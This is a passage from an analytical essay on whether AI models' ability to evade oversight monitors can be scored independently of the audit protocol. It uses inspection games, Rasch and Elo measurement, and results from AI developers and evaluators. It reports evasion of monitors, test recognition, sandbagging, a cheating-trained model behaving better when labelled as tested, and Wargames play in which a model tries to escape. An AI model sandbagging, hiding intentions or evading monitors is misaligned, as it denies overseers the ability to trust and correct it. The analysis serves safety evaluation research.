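C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, so V is the chance that all the inspections miss the k periods with violations. With two inspections over ten periods, the chance of completing a goal is 33% if it takes four acts and 80% if it takes one. With four inspections, the chances fall to 7% and 60%. Goals that take fewer acts are therefore still easier to complete when both sides play optimally, as they were earlier with a fixed monitor.

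Von Stengel shows that the inspector's best schedule depends on how many periods and inspections remain and on the size of the penalty, but not on how many violations the inspectee intends or has already got away with. This matters because real inspectors do not learn of the violations they miss. Von Stengel also proves that the result holds only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward. A blue team that does not know what it has missed faces the same difficulty, but its game may not meet this condition.

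### When the two sides are not strictly opposed

Outside a test, the defender's loss rarely equals the evader's gain. Audits cost money, for example, and both sides may prefer an honest outcome to a caught violation. Kolokoltsov and colleagues give a simple case. An individual who breaks a rule gains 2 without an inspection and loses 1 with one. The inspector loses 2 if a violation goes uninspected, gains 1 from catching one, and loses 1 by inspecting someone honest. At equilibrium the inspector inspects two-thirds of the time and the individual violates one-quarter of the time, so 1 occasion in 12 ends in an uncaught violation.

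If the individual's loss from being caught rises from 1 to 4 and the inspector's payoffs stay the same, the inspector needs to inspect only one-third of the time to keep the individual indifferent between honesty and violation. The individual still violates one-quarter of the time, because that frequency depends on the inspector's payoffs. The chance of an uncaught violation therefore doubles to 1 in 6, even though the individual is no better at evading inspection. Kolokoltsov and colleagues trace the general point to George Tsebelis, who argued that harsher penalties change how often the authorities enforce the law, not how often people break it.

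In 1966 Michael Maschler found that an inspector can gain by announcing a strategy. The inspector publicly commits to the probabilities of inspection, for instance by using a roulette wheel that others can check, but keeps the actual times secret. Suppose that in the two-period game the inspector now loses half a point when a violation is caught, because deterrence has failed, and the inspectee loses a full point.

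Without an announcement, the inspector still inspects in the first period one-third of the time, but the inspectee violates in that period two-thirds of the time. As a result, 56% of games end in an uncaught violation and 22% in a caught one. If the inspector publicly commits to the same one-third chance, violating early and waiting are equally good for the inspectee. In the solution, the inspectee waits, then violates only if the inspection has already been used. Only 33% of games then end in an uncaught violation, none end in a caught one, and the inspector's expected loss halves. The inspector can break the tie by committing to slightly more than one-third, which makes waiting strictly better for the inspectee. Von Stengel extends this result to any number of periods, inspections and intended violations.

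Announcing the probabilities produces Maschler's benefit through deterrence, by making the other side less inclined to violate. A capability test would not show this benefit if its rules told the red team to attempt the forbidden goal every time. In the zero-sum game with plans P and Q, for example, announcing the probabilities leaves the value at 0.45. The test's evasion rate is therefore a poor forecast of how often a model would evade oversight in a deployment where deterrence might work and audits are expensive.

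Games that are not zero-sum can also have several equilibria with different payoffs, and then there is no single value to report. Von Stengel had to prove separately that this does not happen in the inspection game. Anyone who wants to use the value as a score can avoid this problem more easily by designing the test so that the two sides compete only over the evasion rate.

### The game value as a score for the model

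Suppose that testers do this. They could then define a score for each model:

V(model, budget) = min over audit plans of (max over methods of the evasion rate)

The minimum covers every plan the blue team can run within its budget, including random mixtures of plans. One blue team's poor plan therefore no longer affects the score, which is a real problem for the strong claim.

Suppose one model can use only method X and another can use only method Y. Plan P gives them evasion rates of 10% and 80%, while plan Q gives them 70% and 20%. The ranking reverses, which is the pattern the strong claim depends on. But a blue team that knows which model it faces would use P against the model with X and Q against the model with Y, so their game values are 10% and 20%. A model with both methods has a game value of 45%, higher than with either method alone, because the blue team can no longer prepare for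 just one. A reversal between two plans therefore does not prove that no sensible ranking exists.

Inspection theorists have long used a similar quantity. Kolokoltsov and colleagues describe an approach by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir that first fixes the probability of a false alarm, α, and then finds the chance of missing a violation under best play:

β(α) = min over δ of (max over ω of β(δ, ω))

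Here δ is the inspector's statistical test and ω is how the inspectee carries out the violation. When attacks are rare, an audit budget roughly fixes the false-positive rate, so β(α) is close to V for a model that always completes the forbidden act.

However, β depends on α, just as V depends on the budget, so the ranking of models may change with α or the budget. In the earlier threshold example, each of the two models had only one way of attacking. If the defence has one monitor and can choose only its threshold, V is the miss rate, and the models' ranking still reverses at a false-positive rate of 10.6%.

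V also depends on which monitors and plans exist. Imagine a model whose only method, Z, succeeds 40% of the time against plan P and 50% against Q. Its value is 40%, so it ranks below the model with X and Y, whose value is 45%. Now suppose the blue team acquires a monitor that makes a third plan, R, possible at the same cost. Under R, X and Y each succeed 20% of the time and Z succeeds 40% of the time. The value of the model with X and Y falls to 20%, while the value of the model with Z stays at 40%. The ranking has reversed, although both sides play perfectly throughout and neither the budget nor the models have changed.

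A new evasion method can never lower the value, because the evader can ignore it, and a new audit plan can never raise it. But the size of the change may differ between models, as it does with plan R.

The value of a game can be hard to compute. Von Stengel points out that his game is tractable because only the number of remaining inspections matters, not the order of earlier ones. With 100 periods and 10 inspections, the inspector can arrange the inspections in about 17 trillion ways, yet for a single intended violation the recursive method needs on the order of 1,000 small games. He expects analysts will have to solve most new games like this by computer. For an evasion test, analysts can't even list all the moves, because a method may be any sequence of outputs the model can produce and a plan may use any monitor the blue team can build.

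Testers measure one or a few attacks against one or a few plans. The result can be above or below the value, as 80% and 10% are in the example with a value of 45%. It cannot be below the value if the red team has found the best possible attack against the plan, or above it if the blue team has found the best possible plan against the attack. Outside small games, neither team can usually tell how close it is to the best possible reply.

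The game value therefore weakens the strong claim but does not refute it. If evaluators agree on a budget and a set of monitors, they can in principle compare models on a common scale that does not depend on any single audit plan. To estimate where a model falls on that scale, both teams must search thoroughly, and how thoroughly they search also affects the score.

### Red-team effort

Suppose a red team knows only method X at first, and each week of work gives it a 20% chance of discovering Y. A blue team that tracks the red team's progress will run plan P until the discovery and then switch to the 5/12 mixture. The expected evasion rate is then 17% after one week, 31% after four and 43% after twelve. If the blue team does not react, the rate jumps to 80% on the day the red team finds Y. If one model is tested for four weeks and another for twelve, the difference in their scores therefore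 partly reflects the length of testing.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported a large effect of attack strategy in an April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview. Its staff tested a monitor that looks for misbehaviour during training. They gave the model examples that the monitor reliably caught and asked it to make them harder to detect. With one attempt per example, none fell below the company's threshold for a severe alarm. With the same model and monitor, but up to 50 attempts and feedback between rounds, about 40% did.

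Anthropic considers the repeated version unrealistically adversarial because it does not train its models against this monitor. It is therefore reasonable to give the single attempt more weight when predicting what will happen in training. The game value assumes that the evader plays as well as possible, so the 40% is more relevant for estimating it, and a longer search might have raised that figure.

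Human testers can put in effort that a model does not, but the result then also depends on their skill. The independent evaluator METR (2026) had a researcher stand in for a model at Anthropic for several weeks. It found that modest effort was enough to get past the existing monitors, but that also monitoring the researcher's notes would have exposed the attempt almost immediately.

Testers also have to get the model to perform as well as it can, which evaluators call elicitation. In its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described testing whether the model could complete a hidden side task while appearing to work only on its main one. It succeeded 18% of the time when the monitor could read its reasoning. The testers had tried different instructions but had not given the model extra training for the task, and Anthropic accepted that it might have succeeded under other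 circumstances. On another test, of rare failures, the company judged the model "clearly under-elicited" and had no confidence in the results.

Instructions that draw the best performance from one model may work badly for another, so comparisons between models can be distorted even if evaluators give every model the same instructions and the same number of hours of elicitation. Anthropic warns on its Alignment Science blog that differences in failure rates between models in its audits may partly reflect its not having found the setup most likely to produce the behaviour in each one.

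### Models that recognise tests or hold back

The game in the worked example has two players, one of which, the red team, tries to get the highest possible evasion rate. In a real test, the model itself may act as a third player. If it recognises the test and acts as though a low score were to its advantage, the red team is relying on a model that isn't trying to maximise the evasion rate.

In the February report, Anthropic said the "biggest challenge" for its alignment assessments, which examine how a model tends to behave, was that a model could reliably identify test scenarios and act differently in them. The company considered this risk adequately managed at that level of capability, partly because it had relied heavily on data from real use. METR, which saw an unredacted version, disagreed mainly on this point, warning in its March 2026 review that recognition of tests might have weakened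 the assessment's results.

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is a related problem for capability tests. Anthropic thought it unlikely that Opus 4.6 could sandbag on mathematics and software engineering, because training had pushed the model to do well on such tasks. It also thought sandbagging unlikely on tests of sabotage, but found it harder to rule out there, where the model had no comparable training. A tester therefore has more reason to trust a low mathematics score than a low evasion rate.

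Anthropic went further in its next large report, in August 2026. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company said that models might recognise tests more consistently than researchers believed, and might also understand more about how they are monitored. It said a model might underperform for two broad reasons, either because it is reluctant to behave dishonestly or because it has a misaligned aim, such as improving its chances of deployment or reducing the monitoring it faces. Both could produce the same low evasion rate, but the low score is itself a successful evasion only when the model has a misaligned aim, and the two cases call for opposite reactions from a developer.

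In an experiment from the August report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek high marks by any means, including cheating. On one coding test, this model cheated significantly less when the instructions described the exercise as a test for cheating, and its written reasoning often explained that not cheating was the desired behaviour. The same label made no significant difference to the version without this training. The experiment measured inclination, not ability, but a similar label on an evasion test could make one model's score too low while leaving another's accurate.

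A model that doesn't always try its hardest can rank below a less capable one. Suppose one model would evade the defence 45% of the time at full effort but makes a serious attempt on only 60% of occasions. Its measured rate would be 27%, so it would rank below a fully cooperative model with a true rate of 30%.

Testers can look for signs that a model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. In the April update, Anthropic reported that better instructions did not significantly raise Mythos Preview's success at hiding a side task, and that a variant trained to comply with harmful requests did slightly worse than the original. These results make it less likely that refusals or one badly worded instruction caused the low scores. Anthropic acknowledged that the model could still have been sandbagging for other reasons, because it could probably tell that the tasks were tests and had no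 extra training on them.

Anthropic expects that training a model directly against the monitor would produce unrealistically high scores, even though training worked for mathematics. The model would learn to beat that particular monitor, so the testers would be measuring an ability they had partly created. Anthropic prefers the idea of training a model to have a hidden goal and then observing it in ordinary work, which would not require instructions that reveal the test.

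The difficulty is greatest when a developer uses low evasion scores to justify its other tests, arguing that a model with weak covert abilities could not have hidden bad intentions during an alignment assessment. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that current capability evaluations do not strongly support claims that such assessments are reliable. The developer's reasoning is partly circular, because a model able to hide its intentions might also be able to hide its ability. According to Mowshowitz, the August report concedes that many of its other conclusions would fail if models did have strong covert capabilities. Evidence from training and from monitored everyday use can partly address this problem, since it does not depend on the model's performance in a staged test, but neither source shows how often the model would evade monitoring if it tried its hardest.

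## When a model could have a score of its own

A model could have a score of its own if the gap between it and any other model were the same under every protocol. Evasion rates could still vary with the monitor, because a correction for the protocol would account for that. In the 1950s and 1960s, the Danish statistician Georg Rasch worked out what this kind of measurement requires, after trying to compare schoolchildren who had taken different tests.

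### Rasch's model

Rasch (1977), in *On Specific Objectivity*, traces the idea to a request from the Danish Ministry of Social Affairs in 1951. The ministry wanted to know how reading had developed in 125 young people who had needed extra teaching at school. They had taken many reading tests over the years, but the texts got harder as they improved, so nobody could compare the error counts directly. In an experiment the next year, about 500 pupils each read two or three of the texts. A pupil who made twice as many mistakes as another pupil in one text tended to make about twice as many in a second text. The expected number of mistakes could therefore be written as one number for the pupil multiplied by one number for the text.

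For answers that are simply right or wrong, Rasch (1961), in *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology*, proposed a model that in today's notation reads:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − b

This is the item response formula from earlier, with ability θ, difficulty b and the sharpness a fixed at 1 for every question. The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds of a right answer. When two people face the same question, b is the same for both and drops out:

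ln(odds of person 1) − ln(odds of person 2) = θ₁ − θ₂

In a Rasch model, if one person's odds of success are four times another's on an easy question, they are also four times as high on a hard one, because the question's difficulty cancels out. In 1959 Rasch explained his reading model to the economist Ragnar Frisch, who was struck that the number for the person had likewise cancelled out of the formula for comparing two texts. Rasch had not seen how unusual this was, and he realised why it mattered only some days later.

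Rasch called this property specific objectivity. Tutz (2024), in *Invariance of comparisons*, quotes Rasch's 1961 requirement that a comparison between two people should not depend on which items they answered or on who else took part. The same goes for a comparison between two items. *On Specific Objectivity* likens doing without this requirement to letting the heights of books on a shelf affect whether a bottle holds more than a glass.

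In an evasion test, the whole protocol serves as the item. Rasch assumed that earlier answers don't influence later ones and left learning and adaptation to a different kind of theory, so his model can apply only to protocols that stay fixed during the test.

### Checking a table of evasion rates

Suppose that two models, C and D, each face the same three monitors:

| | Strict monitor | Medium monitor | Lenient monitor |
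|---|---|---|---|
| Model C's evasion rate | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Model D's evasion rate | 50% | 80% | 94% |
| Model C's odds | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |
| Model D's odds | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Odds ratio | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The 94% is rounded from 16/17. The odds ratio between models D and C is 4 throughout, so the results are separable. Model D's ability exceeds model C's by ln 4, or 1.39, whichever monitor the testers use. Its lead in percentage points is 30, 30 and 14, but the smaller lead under the lenient monitor doesn't mean the models are closer in ability.

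A separable table also lets testers predict results they have not collected. If model C evades a fourth monitor 10% of the time, its odds are 1 to 9, so model D's odds should be 4 to 9, an evasion rate of 31%. Running model D against that monitor would test the scale, because the prediction could turn out wrong.

Models A and B, which swapped ranks when the audit budget grew, give a very different result. At a false-positive rate of 1%, model A's odds of getting an attack past the monitor are about 14 times model B's. The ratio falls to 2.3 at 5%, 1.1 at 10% and 0.37 at 20%. Because it crosses 1, the ranking reverses and the results are not separable.

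Real results contain sampling error, which makes small departures hard to detect. With 200 attempts in each cell of the table for models C and D, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio would run from about 2.6 to 6.2 under the strict monitor and from about 2 to 8 under the lenient one, so testers could easily miss a true fall from 4 to 3. The same number of attempts would be more than enough to detect the reversal between models A and B, where the intervals would be about 7 to 27 with a 1% false-positive rate and 0.2 to 0.7 with a 20% rate. Testers can therefore detect a large reversal with fairly few attempts, but need far more data to show that a ratio is constant.

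### When the odds ratio changes but the ranking does not

A changing odds ratio rules out Rasch's model, but it doesn't necessarily rule out a score for the AI model alone, because the logarithm of the odds may be the wrong scale. Tutz shows that person and item also separate in any model of the form p = F(θ − b), where F is a steadily rising curve that is the same for everyone.

In one of the earlier signal detection examples, each model can have a score of its own. Suppose two models' attacks have mean suspicion scores of 1 and 2, both with the same spread as honest outputs. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the monitor misses 61% of the first model's attacks and 24% of the second's, an odds ratio of 5.1. At a rate of 0.1%, it misses 98% and 86%, and the ratio rises to 8.6. But the miss rate is Φ(t − μ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, t is the monitor's threshold and μ is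 the model's mean score. If the tester applies the inverse of Φ to the miss rates, the gap between the models is exactly 1 at every threshold. The results are therefore separable, though a tester who looked only at odds would not have found this.

A more general check comes from additive conjoint measurement, a theory that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published in 1964. It tests whether the entries in a table can be rescaled, without changing their order, so that each is the sum of a number for its row and a number for its column. *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*, by Perline, Wright and Wainer, presents Rasch's model as a special case of this theory and describes two conditions that involve only the order of the entries.

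One condition is that the rows must keep the same order in every column, and the columns the same order in every row. For evasion tests, the models must rank in the same order under every monitor, and the monitors must rank in the same order against every model. Models A and B don't meet this condition. Rescaling that preserves order can't fix this, because it never changes which of two evasion rates is higher.

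The other condition, double cancellation, is easier to follow with numbers:

| | Strict monitor | Medium monitor | Lenient monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 10% | 30% | 40% |
| Middling model | 25% | 35% | 60% |
| Strong model | 45% | 55% | 70% |

The weak model does better against the medium monitor (30%) than the middling model does against the strict one (25%), so on an additive scale, relaxing the monitor from strict to medium must add more than improving the model from weak to middling. The middling model also does better against the lenient monitor (60%) than the strong model does against the medium one (55%), so relaxing the monitor from medium to lenient must add more than improving the model from middling to strong. Together, these imply that the weak model should do better against the lenient monitor than the strong model does against the strict one. It does worse (40%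 versus 45%), so no additive scale fits these results.

Yet every monitor in this table ranks the three models in the same order. For these results, the strong claim is right that the models can't be placed on an additive scale apart from the monitor, but wrong that they can't be ranked. A regulator could use the results to learn which model is better at evasion. But a single number per model wouldn't show how much better it is, or how the strong model would do against a fourth monitor.

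Random audits are a simpler example of the same situation. Suppose a forbidden goal takes one act, every model always completes it, and the defence audits 10% of outputs at random with auditors who recognise every attack. Every model then evades the defence 90% of the time, so the odds ratio between any two of them is 1. If a monitor under another protocol separates two of these models by an odds ratio of 4, no additive scale can cover both protocols, because on such a scale two models that are equal under one protocol must be equal under all.

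Passing both order conditions is encouraging but not conclusive, because Perline and colleagues point out that the conditions are necessary for additivity but not sufficient. They also fitted Rasch's model to nine yes-or-no facts about 490 released prisoners, such as whether the person had a job before prison. The overall fit was good, and only one of the nine items fitted poorly, but the difficulty of six items varied significantly between groups with different total scores. A good average fit across many models and monitors could hide the same kind of instability, which matters when comparing a weak model with a strong one.

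### What an average assumes

Treating a model's average evasion rate over several monitors as its ability requires a strong assumption. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) prove this for ordinary benchmarks in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*. If the total score contains all the information the answers hold about a model's ability, and the answers are independent given that ability, then the answers must follow Rasch's model.

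They used the result to find flawed benchmark questions. Under Rasch's model, a language model that gets one question right should be more likely to get the others right too, so a question that strong models tend to fail and weak ones tend to pass is suspect. Across nine benchmarks, experts found evident flaws in up to 84% of the questions that this method flagged. Many were ambiguous or had a wrong answer in the key. The same statistics would flag a monitor that catches strong models more often than weak ones, but that monitor need not be faulty, because it may be good at spotting whatever the strong models do.

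The difference matters because followers of Rasch firmly hold that when answers depart from the model, the developer should revise the test and keep the model (Meyer, Griston and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing*). That is reasonable for an examination, where the items exist only to measure students. In oversight, it would mean dropping a monitor from the test because it reverses the usual ranking, even if it is the monitor a company actually runs. The remaining monitors would yield a neat scale, but it would be a poor measure of that company's risk.

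There is also reason to expect misfit in AI systems generally. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) argues that any score treated as evidence of capability presupposes a theory of what capability is. The theories that testers borrow from psychology assume that a test-taker's errors are random noise. According to Jo and Wilson, AI systems systematically violate this assumption because their performance shifts with the wording of a question, the generation settings and the surrounding context. If two models respond differently to the same change of context, the shift depends on the model and the protocol together, which makes it an interaction. However, their argument concerns question answering and does not establish how large such interactions are in evasion tests.

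### Elo ratings

Chess players have long used a close relative of Rasch's model. The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, gives each player i a rating rᵢ and predicts results from the difference between two ratings. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, give the formula:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400))

A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. The equation differs from Rasch's only in its units and in using the opponent's rating in place of the question's difficulty. Andrich, in *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling*, found a similar link in psychology, where a logistic version of an older method for comparing items in pairs leads to the same equation as Rasch's. An evasion test can also be treated as a contest, between a model and a protocol. In the separable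 table, model D's rating would be about 241 points above model C's, because 400 × log₁₀ 4 is about 241.

Adding 100 points to every rating changes no prediction, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary. A tester therefore cannot get an evasion rate from a model's rating of 1,500 without also knowing the rating of the protocol it will face. Meyer and colleagues make the same point about Rasch's scale, where the distances between measures are invariant but the measures themselves are not. So the weak claim holds even when everything is separable. A model can have a rating of its own, but converting that rating into an evasion rate still requires a stated protocol.

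Ratings also depend on the pool of opponents. If the results are additive, the pool affects only the precision of the ratings and where the zero falls. Otherwise, it can change which model ranks first. Suppose model A gets 95% of its attacks past the monitor when the false-positive rate is 1%, and 9% when it is 20%. For model B, the figures are 59% and 22%. When every model faces every protocol equally often, Elo ranks models by their total successes. With one protocol at each rate in the pool, model A averages 52% and model B 40%. If the testers include four versions of the 20% protocol and only one of the 1% protocol, the averages become 27% and 29%, and model B ranks first.

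Marris, Lanctot and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria*, object to plain averages for this reason, and because real opponents favour their strongest strategies. Nash averaging instead weights the opponents as they would appear if both sides played optimally, so duplicates make no difference. For models A and B, the defence would always choose the 20% protocol, because it lowers both evasion rates. The 1% results would then get no weight, though they may be the only relevant ones for a company with few auditors. Lanctot and colleagues criticise Nash averaging for discarding data like this. They prefer to treat each task as a voter that ranks the contestants, with the evaluator deciding how much each vote counts. If protocols were the voters, the ranking would depend on the evaluator's choice of weights, but readers could see that choice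 and disagree with it.

### Consistent rankings that Elo gets wrong

A set of results is transitive if, whenever player 1 usually beats player 2 and player 2 usually beats player 3, player 1 also usually beats player 3. Transitive results can still fail to fit a single Elo rating for each player, because Elo also requires the logarithms of the odds to add. The log odds of player 1 beating player 3 must equal the log odds of player 1 beating player 2 plus those of player 2 beating player 3.

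*On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) describes a three-player game in which this fails badly. Player 1 has a slight edge over both of the others, and player 2 almost always beats player 3. Suppose the slight edge is 55% and the large one 95%. Player 1 then expects 1.10 wins from one game against each opponent, while player 2 expects 1.40. Elo therefore gives player 2 the higher rating and wrongly predicts that player 2 will usually beat player 1. This happens even though the game has no cycles and the three pairwise results are enough to identify player 1 as the best.

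The example by Lanctot and colleagues shows how the make-up of the pool can make such errors worse. Player 1 beats player 2 in 55% of games, player 2 beats player 3 in 52%, and player 1 beats player 3 in 90%. If the log-odds added up, the first two figures would imply a rate of only 57% for the third. With one copy of each player, the best-fitting Elo ratings give a rate of 78%. With ten copies of player 2, they give 63.1%, because most of the data now come from the two close match-ups, although the true rate is still 90%. Developers often release families of closely related models, and a test that included ten versions of one monitor could distort the ratings in a similar way.

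Two numbers per player may be enough when one is not. Bertrand and colleagues give each player a pair of scores, u and v, and predict results with the formula σ(uᵢvⱼ − vᵢuⱼ). This formula ranks the players in their example correctly, and it predicted the results of real games significantly better than Elo did. Similarly, for models A and B, the mean and spread of each model's suspicion scores together predict its miss rate at every threshold of that monitor, though no single number can. So even when separability fails, a short profile of each model may replace a single score, without a separate evaluation for every protocol, although two profiles, unlike two numbers, cannot always be ranked.

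### Perfect play as a fixed point

In some games, perfect play can replace the arbitrary zero on the rating scale. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AI players of Hex, in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. An existing program, MoHex, can play Hex perfectly on boards up to nine by nine. Jones set its rating to zero, so every other rating showed how far a player fell short of perfect play. The best of the trained players performed as well as MoHex.

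The anchor also makes it possible to measure the game itself. Jones found that the distance between random and perfect play grew by about 500 Elo points each time the board gained one row and column. Because of the anchor, a rating of −500 means the same thing regardless of who else was in the pool, at least for contestants whose results are additive.

Oversight has no equivalent of MoHex. Outside small inspection games, nobody can list all the possible defences, so nobody knows what a perfect overseer would be. Evaluators can set a particular monitor's rating at zero, but that is a convention, and a better monitor may appear the following month. A fixed point also would not repair results that fail to add up, because it only sets where a scale starts and doesn't establish that one exists.

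### The superhuman Go program that lost to a weak player

Go is too large for anyone to compute perfect play, so Go programs are judged by their results against other strong players. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested how far those results carry over to other opponents. They trained opponents specifically to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. These opponents could feed board positions to KataGo's neural network and see its output, but in the games they could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

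The first opponent was trained with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo and won 99.9% of its games when KataGo did not search ahead. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. The researchers then added a rule that prevented such passes. The patched program was about as strong as the original, winning 456 of 1,000 games against it without search. Training against the patched program produced a new opponent that used an entirely different method and won all 1,048 of its games when KataGo did not search. The new opponent also won 95.7% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a level that Wang and colleagues estimate to be well above the best human players. At ten million positions per move, it still won 72%.

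Both opponents lose to human amateurs. The results form a cycle in which KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the specially trained opponent, and that opponent beats KataGo. Under the Elo formula, a win rate of 95.7% would put the opponent about 540 points above KataGo, while its losses to amateurs would put it below ordinary club players, so no single rating fits both results. The cycle was surprising because earlier research had suggested that games like Go become more transitive as skill increases.

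The contest could be called unfair, since the opponent trained against a fixed program whose network it could consult as often as it liked. That limits what the win rates show about ordinary tournaments. But the same opponent also beat other superhuman programs that it had never trained against, and human experts learned its method well enough to beat several such programs consistently without a computer's help. Wang and colleagues also found that the core weakness persisted in versions of KataGo trained to resist the attack. That training improved the program's record against one opponent but gave the researchers little information about how it would do against the next.

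The Go result matters for monitors as much as for models. A monitor can earn a high rating by catching many capable evaders and still be vulnerable to one that does poorly against other monitors. The Go result shows that great strength against a wide range of opponents is not enough to rule out such gaps, though it does not establish that real monitors have them. A tester who has rated a monitor against ten models should therefore be cautious about using the rating to predict how the monitor will do against an eleventh.

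### Which results would settle the strong claim

The definition of an evasion test therefore cannot settle whether the strong claim is true. The claim fails for models C and D, whose results fit on a common scale, and holds for models A and B, whose ranking depends on the protocol. Results like those of the weak, middling and strong models fall in between, because the ranking stays the same across protocols but the results don't fit on a common scale. Which of these cases describes real AI systems is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between sets of models and monitors.

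Whether a model has a score of its own could also change over time. *Specific objectivity*, a short note on Rasch's term, uses "local objectivity" for cases in which testers have found that relative measures do not depend on the instrument. Such a finding covers the instruments they tried. If five monitors that all read finished work give a constant odds ratio, that is good evidence about a sixth monitor of the same type but much weaker evidence about one that reads a model's internal activations. The same caution applies to a new model that works differently from those already on the scale.

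To find out whether the gaps between models stay the same when the monitor changes, testers would have to run several models against several protocols in every combination, keep each protocol fixed, and publish the full table of results with the number of attempts in each cell. They cannot learn this from a single evasion rate per model, however carefully measured.

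## What contests between AI overseers and AI evaders have measured

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, came close to running such a test. They had 14 language models play four games in which one side tries to escape oversight and the other tries to prevent it, pairing every overseer with every evader. They wanted to know how well a weaker model can oversee a stronger one, but the results also bear on whether evasion ability can be measured on a scale of its own.

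### Two ratings for every model

Each game ends in a win for the overseer or the evader. Engels and colleagues used the share of wins in every pairing to fit two Elo ratings for each model, one as overseer and one as evader. A single rating would have hidden any difference between the two skills, since a model that is good at catching deception is not necessarily good at deceiving.

They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability. As a proxy they used its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. They expected three phases. Below some minimum ability g₁ a model cannot really play the game, so its rating is flat. Above g₁ the rating rises in a straight line, and beyond a second point g₂ the model plays as well as the game allows:

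game rating = E₁ if g ≤ g₁

game rating = E₁ + α(g − g₁) if g₁ < g < g₂

game rating = E₂ if g ≥ g₂

The slope α is the number of rating points a model gains in the game for each extra point of general ability. Engels and colleagues first tried the formula on a counting game in which two players take turns adding between one and four to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The models wrote programs to play it. Their ratings went through all three phases and levelled off once the programs had found the winning strategy. For games that did not show every phase, the researchers chose a simpler fit using a statistical criterion that penalises unnecessary parameters.

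### The four games

In Mafia, a party game, one player secretly works against five villagers and eliminates them one by one, while the group discusses who the culprit is and votes players out. The villagers act as the overseers. The culprit's and the overseers' ratings both rose roughly linearly with general ability, and the overseers' rose faster. Engels and colleagues tested only this line-up and warn that more culprits or extra roles could change the slopes.

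In Debate, two debaters argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge picks one. The judge is the overseer and the debaters are the evaders. More capable judges earned higher ratings, but the debaters' ratings stayed flat as their capability rose. Engels and colleagues expected this because debate is adversarial. More capable debaters argue better for both the false answer and the true one. The flat rating is therefore poor evidence about how well a more capable model would mislead a judge when nobody argues back. Results were similar on two other question sets, but on a third, made up of yes-or-no questions, the judges' ratings were mostly flat too.

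In Backdoor Code, the evader hides a fault in a short program and wins if the program still passes its ordinary tests, the fault works, and the overseer reviews the code without flagging it. Both ratings rose with general ability, but this time the evaders' rose faster. But the overseers started with a large advantage, and even the strongest evaders won only about half their games against the weakest overseers.

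Wargames is a role-play about an AI company. The evader plays an AI system trying to get free, the overseer plays the system monitoring it, and a third model narrates events and names the winner after five rounds. Each pair of models played 50 times. The overseers' rating rose and the evaders' stayed mostly flat, though the team's online summary, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, describes the evaders' rating as rising slowly, with a much noisier fit. Engels and colleagues suggest that stronger evaders may not have won more because all the models used similar strategies. The narrator, which was always Gemini 2.0 Flash, could be another reason, because a better plan helps the evader only if the narrator recognises it as better.

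| Game | Overseer's rating as ability grows | Evader's rating as ability grows | Estimated success of nested oversight at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Rises | Roughly flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises slowly | Rises faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Roughly flat | 9.4% |

### What abler models got better at

An evader in Backdoor Code needs to produce a working fault and have the overseer miss it. These requirements correspond to the two factors of S(model, protocol), P(act) and P(missed, given the act). Engels and colleagues looked at them separately. More capable models produced working faults more often, but a given overseer was about as likely to miss their faults as those of less capable models.

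The evader's rating in this game therefore mostly reflected programming skill. If a model produces a working fault 30% of the time and the overseer misses half of them, its evasion rate is 15%. A model that always produces a working fault would reach 50% against the same overseer, and only better concealment could raise the rate further. Anyone who extrapolated the upward trend to future models without separating programming skill from concealment would miss this ceiling.

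If more capable models really are no better at concealment, Backdoor Code is evidence against the strong claim. Suppose that model E produces a working fault 30% of the time and model F 60%, while a strict overseer misses 20% of working faults and a lenient one misses 80%, regardless of which model wrote them. The evasion rates for E and F are then 6% and 12% under the strict overseer, and 24% and 48% under the lenient one. Model F's rate is double model E's in both cases, so each model can be scored separately by its rate of working faults, and each overseer by its miss rate. Elo ratings would obscure this because they add log-odds, whereas here the evasion rate is the product of the two rates. Model F's lead would be 132 Elo points under the strict overseer and 186 under the lenient one.

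There are three reasons to treat the finding with caution. Engels and colleagues say that the faults were simpler than real ones and often obvious to a human reader, so a model good at concealment had little chance to show it. More capable models may also have produced working faults in harder programs, which would mean the overseers were not reviewing comparable work. Finally, the conditions for winning involve no honest programs, so under those conditions alone an overseer that flagged everything would never lose. An overseer's rating is therefore weak evidence of how well it would do with a limited audit budget.

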